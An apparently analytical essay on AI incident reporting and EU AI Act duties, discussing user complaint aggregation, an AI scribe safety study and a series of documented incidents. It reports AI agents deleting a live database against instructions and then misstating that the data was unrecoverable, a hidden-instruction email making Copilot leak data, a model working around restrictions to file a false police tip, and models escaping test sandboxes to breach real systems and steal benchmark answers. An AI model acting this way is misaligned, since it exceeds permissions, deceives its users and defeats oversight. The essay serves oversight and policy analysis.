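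For problems like this, Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people who use or are affected by a particular AI system report experiences they think were harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time to find patterns, and certain patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or starting an investigation. Public AI incident databases, by contrast, mostly collect news events involving many different systems.

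The administrator of a reporting mechanism could be the company that runs the AI system, an organisation that uses it or an outside body. The company knows when it changed the system and can fix it, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. A government agency or charity can apply public or legal pressure, but it has little information beyond the reports, and charities often struggle to fund such work for long. Dai and colleagues knew of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

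Two American systems show why aggregating reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from them. Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to look for side effects that people report unusually often. It has provided the first evidence of several side effects that doctors now recognise.

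AI companies already respond to patterns in informal user complaints. In April 2025, users complained on social media that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered them, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Likes and reposts in effect aggregated the complaints, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives developing spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, but no similarly quick fix followed. Dai and colleagues think this was partly because the problem was more complex and partly because Reddit was less effective at turning individual stories into evidence of a pattern.

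The GPT-4o complaints were easier for OpenAI to notice because they concerned a famous product that it runs itself. People using a meeting assistant may not know whose model it contains, and even a popular post about the assistant might never reach the model provider. Complaints about a serious fault that affects a few hundred users of a specialised product are also much less likely to spread on social media than complaints about an overly flattering chatbot.

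### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a more systematic approach in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. The researchers studied comments that doctors at a large US hospital system left in the app of one scribe company, Abridge, between June 2024 and October 2025.

| Measure | Number |
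|---|---|
| Appointments | 50,123 |
| Appointments with a written comment | 467 (0.93%) |
| Doctors in the study | 470 |
| Doctors who left at least one comment | 55 |
| Doctors who left none | 415 |
| Comments from the most active doctor | 151 |

The researchers removed 77 comments that were not about safety and used software to group the other 390 by topic. The largest group had 72 comments about medication problems, such as wrong names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for changing a dose gradually. Other doctors reported invented diagnoses, missing discussions of surgery and statements attributed to the wrong person.

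These comments are useful because they came from real appointments and from people qualified to recognise the mistakes. A tester might check whether the scribe spells drug names correctly but not think about how it records a plan to reduce a dose over several weeks. The hospital can also act on the reports by warning its doctors and asking the scribe's developer for changes.

However, the comments are a poor guide to which problems are most common. Another 67 comments were about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. This does not show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at cardiology, where doctors may have commented less. A lack of comments is also hard to interpret, since a doctor may correct a mistake in the notes without reporting it.

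Reports can also get lost between companies, and each additional company makes this more likely. A scribe company that uses another company's model has to decide whether an error came from the model and whether to report it to the model provider. Suppose users report one failure in ten to the scribe company, which passes on one report in five. The model provider then receives reports of 2% of failures, so on average 50 failures will have happened by the time it receives its first report.

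### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

It is tempting to divide the 390 safety comments by the 50,123 appointments and conclude that the scribe made a safety-related mistake in about 0.8% of them. But that figure measures how often doctors reported a problem. If every report is about a different, genuine failure, then:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

The true rate would be about 1.6% if doctors reported half of the mistakes, and about 16% if they reported one in twenty. The comments fit both rates equally well, so Dai and colleagues treat them as signals that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. Measuring the rate would require checking a random sample of notes for mistakes, including notes that nobody had complained about.

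The researchers at least knew how many appointments there had been. Without a count of uses, even a comparison between products can be misleading. If one product generates 100 reports from a million uses and another generates 10 reports from 10,000 uses, the second has fewer reports but ten times as many per use. A model provider has this count only for the use that it hosts.

Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. If reports double in a month, the model may have become worse, but more people may also have started using it or learned from a newspaper article where to complain. If reports stop, the company may have fixed the problem or made the reporting button harder to find.

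### How reports can still reveal a risky kind of product

An administrator can sometimes identify a group at higher risk without knowing the failure rate. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system or whom it affects. They then allow for the possibility that the group simply reports more:

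group's risk relative to average ≥ *β* / *b*

Here *β* is the minimum factor by which the group is over-represented among reports, and *b* is the most by which its reports per actual harm could exceed the average. For example, if a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it files at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

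Dai and colleagues tested this idea on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They used government data on who had received the vaccines and processed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021, checking 29 groups defined by age and sex. Because they checked repeatedly, they used statistical tests that limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole period. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the threshold. The studies that originally identified young men as the most affected group used far more data. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, and in practice someone would first have had to suspect it.

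A model provider could use the same method to compare integrations. Suppose products that let a model control a browser make up 5% of its use but 15% of reports about unauthorised actions. Their share of reports is then three times their share of use. If their users file at most 1.5 times as many reports per harm as average, the true risk is at least twice the average. With enough reports to rule out chance, this would be a good reason to reassess the model with a browser. A provider that hosts the model could estimate the share of use from the tools listed in each request, but the reports would also need to identify the product.

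A test that uses reports to flag groups at risk can help a provider decide where to look, but it works poorly for people who rarely report. Job applicants who don't know that software ranked them will send few reports, however unfairly it treats them. The test would not flag them, and a provider that mistook this for evidence of safety might never test the hiring products that were harming them.

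## What documented incidents show

A detailed account of a failure can show how it got past the provider's tests, who noticed it and how long it took to notice. Companies and outside researchers have described several incidents since April 2025 in enough detail to compare them. Few clearly meet the legal definition of a serious incident, the only kind that a model provider must report to the AI Office.

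### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm, which Sidhu and colleagues list:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
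- serious harm to property or the environment

Although the definition refers to AI systems, Article 55 uses the same term in setting out model providers' duties, so a model provider may have to report a failure in a downstream product. For example, if the hiring assistant broke discrimination law, the provider might have to report it, even though unfair rankings in one product are unlikely to be a systemic risk.

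It can be hard to decide whether a model "indirectly" led to a harm. Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), an incident is a cause if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it, and secondary effects count. The draft covers high-risk systems, but the test under Article 55 would probably be similar. If the legal-research product filed the wrong document and the client lost the case, someone would have to show that the right document would have changed the result.

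Measure 9.3 of the Code sets deadlines for the first report according to the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

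The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. Providers must report harm if they reasonably suspect that the model caused it, even without proof.

The deadlines run from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement. Suppose a model in a hospital product contributes to a death on 1 March. The hospital tells the product's maker in April, and the maker tells the model provider on 1 June. The provider's deadline is then 11 June, 102 days after the death.

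The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, what the provider has done and what it recommends the authorities do. A root cause analysis can follow. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the Commission's form for these reports to 4 November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

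In Zacherl's copy of the Code, an incident counts as resolved only when the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A serious incident should therefore lead to at least a partial reassessment. Providers do not have to report a near miss separately, but their final report on a serious incident must include any connected pattern of near misses they have detected.

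### Six incidents

Before release, OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that its automated tests looked good and that people in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It finished the roll-out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The live trial was a small version of staged release, and it failed to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

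Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, not in the model. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two faults, both introduced on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made the model choose the wrong words. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

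Replit sells an AI agent, built largely on Anthropic's Claude models, that writes and runs software. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered the data and described the episode on social media. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

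**Microsoft 365 Copilot.** Researchers at Aim Security found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot, an office assistant that Microsoft built on OpenAI's models, leak a company's internal data. The recipient did not have to click on anything, and the researchers got past Microsoft's filter against such attacks. They reported the flaw in January 2025, and a complete fix took about five months. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

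In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts using Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the activity to a spying campaign by a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It presented the work as legitimate security testing to hide its purpose. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, warned the organisations and contacted the authorities.

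In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes similar actions on other real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. No customer's product was involved, but Haiku 4.5 was already on the market, and many products let a released model fill in web forms.

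The table asks the same questions of each incident. The column on reassessment covers only what the companies have made public.

| Incident | Tested beforehand? | Foreseeable? | Who noticed? | How long did it take? | What changed? | Model reassessed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, but not for sycophancy | Yes | Users and OpenAI | About 3 days to start of withdrawal | Update withdrawn, new tests | Behaviour reviewed, release process revised |
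| Claude's three faults | Model yes, later faults no | Broadly, but not the specific faults | Users | About 30 days to first fix of the earliest fault | Faults fixed, continuous tests on live systems | Not needed, since the model was unchanged |
| Replit's agent | Not for this case, as far as is known | Yes | The customer | Noticed almost at once | Live databases separated | No sign of it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A filter existed, but failed | Yes | Outside researchers | About 5 months from report to full fix | Product fixed | No sign of it |
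| Spying campaign | Yes, for hacking ability in general | Yes | Anthropic's account monitoring | Start unknown, 10 days to investigate | Accounts closed, better detection | No separate one |
| False police tip | It happened in evaluations or internal use | Yes | Anthropic | About 2 months | Live internet access suspended for internal evaluations | Behaviour investigated |

### What the tests missed and who noticed

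Providers could have foreseen most of these failures without predicting an unusual integration. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. In 2023, researchers had described attacks through hidden instructions, and any engineer would worry about an agent with permission to delete a live database. Few of these failures therefore happened because there were too many possible integrations to test. More often, a company had not tested for a known danger or had relied on a safeguard that did not work.

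That supports better testing, but the need for a missing test looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good test results or a few experts' unease, and it must have faced the same choice before other releases that turned out fine.

Claude's faults are the clearest case for monitoring. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May, so no test before release could have found a fault that engineers introduced in August. The faults also varied with how customers reached the model. In the worst hour, a company using Anthropic's own service could have seen one request in six go wrong. On Amazon's cloud platform, the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a downstream provider there would have had little reason to complain.

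Monitoring was also essential in the spying case. Tests can show that a model can help with hacking, but not who will ask it to or under what pretext. Anthropic could see the accounts only because the group used Anthropic's product rather than a downloaded model.

A customer and a team of researchers found the two failures in other companies' products, and Replit and Microsoft fixed them. There is no public sign that the model provider noticed either problem first. Replit has used Claude through Google's cloud platform, where Anthropic may see much less than it does on its own service. Each fix protects only one product. Other companies that have given an agent access to a live database will learn from Replit's failure only if they happen to read about it, and the model provider's tests may not change.

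There is little public information about how often companies reassess a model after an incident. The GPT-4o, Replit and Copilot cases all began before the EU's duties for model providers took effect in August 2025. In later cases, a company may have updated its Model Report and sent it only to the AI Office. Companies' public accounts mostly describe changes to tests, filters and permissions. Of the six cases, only the spying campaign fairly clearly involved a serious cybersecurity breach of the kind named in the Code.

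### When the test itself causes the incident

The most serious publicly known incidents of 2026 began outside customers' products. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, report that OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one.

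Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment and gained access to the internet while OpenAI was evaluating models' hacking skills. The model then broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure to get the solutions to the benchmark it was taking. According to Küsters, two OpenAI employees reconstructed these events at a security conference on 5 August.

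Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

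*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini model found information online, guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of its test, and got into the systems of three real companies.

Monitoring downstream products could not have caught any of these incidents, because none involved one, but closer monitoring of the tests might have. The companies ran the models on their own computers and could in principle see everything the models did, yet Hugging Face was the first to make its breach public. Being able to see what a model does is of limited use if nobody is watching or if the model acts faster than the people watching it.

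The incidents also weaken the argument that failures in a laboratory harm nobody, which is true only if the laboratory is cut off from outside systems. To test a model with a browser, stored passwords and no human approval, as the legal-research example would require, a provider has to build a realistic copy of the internet or accept some of the risk it is trying to measure. Anthropic's decision to suspend live internet access makes its evaluations safer but probably also less realistic.

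Even so, these tests exposed a dangerous tendency before some of the models reached any customer. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be a reason to update a Model Report, so a provider may have to reassess a released model because of what an unreleased one did.

### Whether the companies had to report these incidents

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not do so for future ones. Future incidents may lack some features of the Hugging Face case that made a duty to report easier to establish.

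GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the German wiki incident alongside an unreleased model. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI considered the unreleased model chiefly responsible, and that the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market. If an unreleased model had acted alone, its developer could argue that Article 55 did not apply. Küsters also links the reporting duty to market access.

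Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the opposite view and warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Recital 97 offers some support. It excludes a company's own model from the rules only when the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Code also requires signatories to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, as act legal points out. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope, so this would not settle the matter for a company that had not signed.

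The Act's exemption for research and testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. A developer could argue that it never intended a real-world test, and Hugging Face could answer that its systems were real regardless of intent. The second argument seems stronger, because laboratory work is exempt on the grounds that it stays in the laboratory, but no court has decided the point.

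Hugging Face suffered a breach, whereas the agents that took over a German wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, according to TNW. The Commission nevertheless confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, named after RubyGems, a public repository of Ruby software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

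OpenAI therefore reported one incident without demonstrated harm and not another. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot check them. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies in general now decide how, when and what to report.

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a "critical safety incident" under the state's SB 53, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law requires developers to report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers stolen weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer and materially increases such a risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same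 definition.

GovAI adds that even when the EU rules require a report, they do not require an independent investigation. The company whose model caused the incident works out what went wrong and decides how much to publish. In the Hugging Face case, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

The arguments about unreleased models and laboratory testing do not apply to an ordinary customer's integration, because the model is on the market and the use is real. It can still be unclear whether an incident is severe enough to report. If the legal-research agent submitted a hundred wrong forms and court staff corrected them all, the model provider could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, although those near misses would be valuable evidence for anyone building another product.

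### What the Commission has asked

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Regnier also mentioned the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models, and that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

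The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report of 14 October.

In November the Commission followed up with the questions that Uuk summarises, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. An answer to the first could fill the largest gap in the public record, since outsiders know only about the incidents that somebody chose to disclose. The answer to the second affects whether monitoring can replace testing before release. If providers are losing the ability to follow what a model is doing, for example because its written reasoning no longer reflects how it reaches a decision, relying on noticing problems after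 release will become less effective as models improve.

None of the November questions is specifically about products built by other companies. That is understandable after the summer's escapes from test environments, but the Commission may learn little from the answers about how well either company monitors its customers' integrations.

### What case reports cannot show

The six incidents in the table are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often models fail. They also don't show that a sixth of failures are misuse, or that users find problems more often than providers do.

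Incidents are difficult to count. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count once or many times, particularly when one model causes it in many deployments. Claude's faults could count as one incident, as three, or as one for each of a very large number of bad replies. Public databases also differ in what they include. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm, so the same year can look better or worse depending on the source.

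The record also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, which distorts detection times as well as the number of cases. If a fault in a model released in 2025 takes four years to come to light, it will not appear in the record until 2029, and until then the average detection time will look shorter than it is. Sycophancy in ChatGPT came to light within days because hundreds of millions of people used the product and many of them posted about it. A hiring assistant that ranks older applicants lower could run for years before anyone noticed.

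Most of the detail about these incidents comes from the companies involved, which know the most about what happened but also choose what to publish. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require incident reports.

Incident records also omit harms that testing prevented, and this omission matters most for the choice between testing and monitoring. Suppose 1,000 integrations of a model would cause serious failures without testing. If tests prevent 950 of these failures and one in ten of the remaining 50 becomes public, the record shows five incidents, all of which got past the tests. The record would also show five incidents if only 50 integrations would ever have failed, the tests prevented none of the failures, and one in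 ten became public.

The two records look the same, but dropping the tests would raise failures from 50 to 1,000 in the first case and leave them at 50 in the second. A list of incidents can't show which case applies, so it doesn't prove that testing does not work.

OpenAI's conclusion about Astra's hacking abilities and Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview are visible results of tests before release. Nobody can count the attacks that an unrestricted release would have made possible, so a provider could learn more by recording what its tests found and what it changed as a result.
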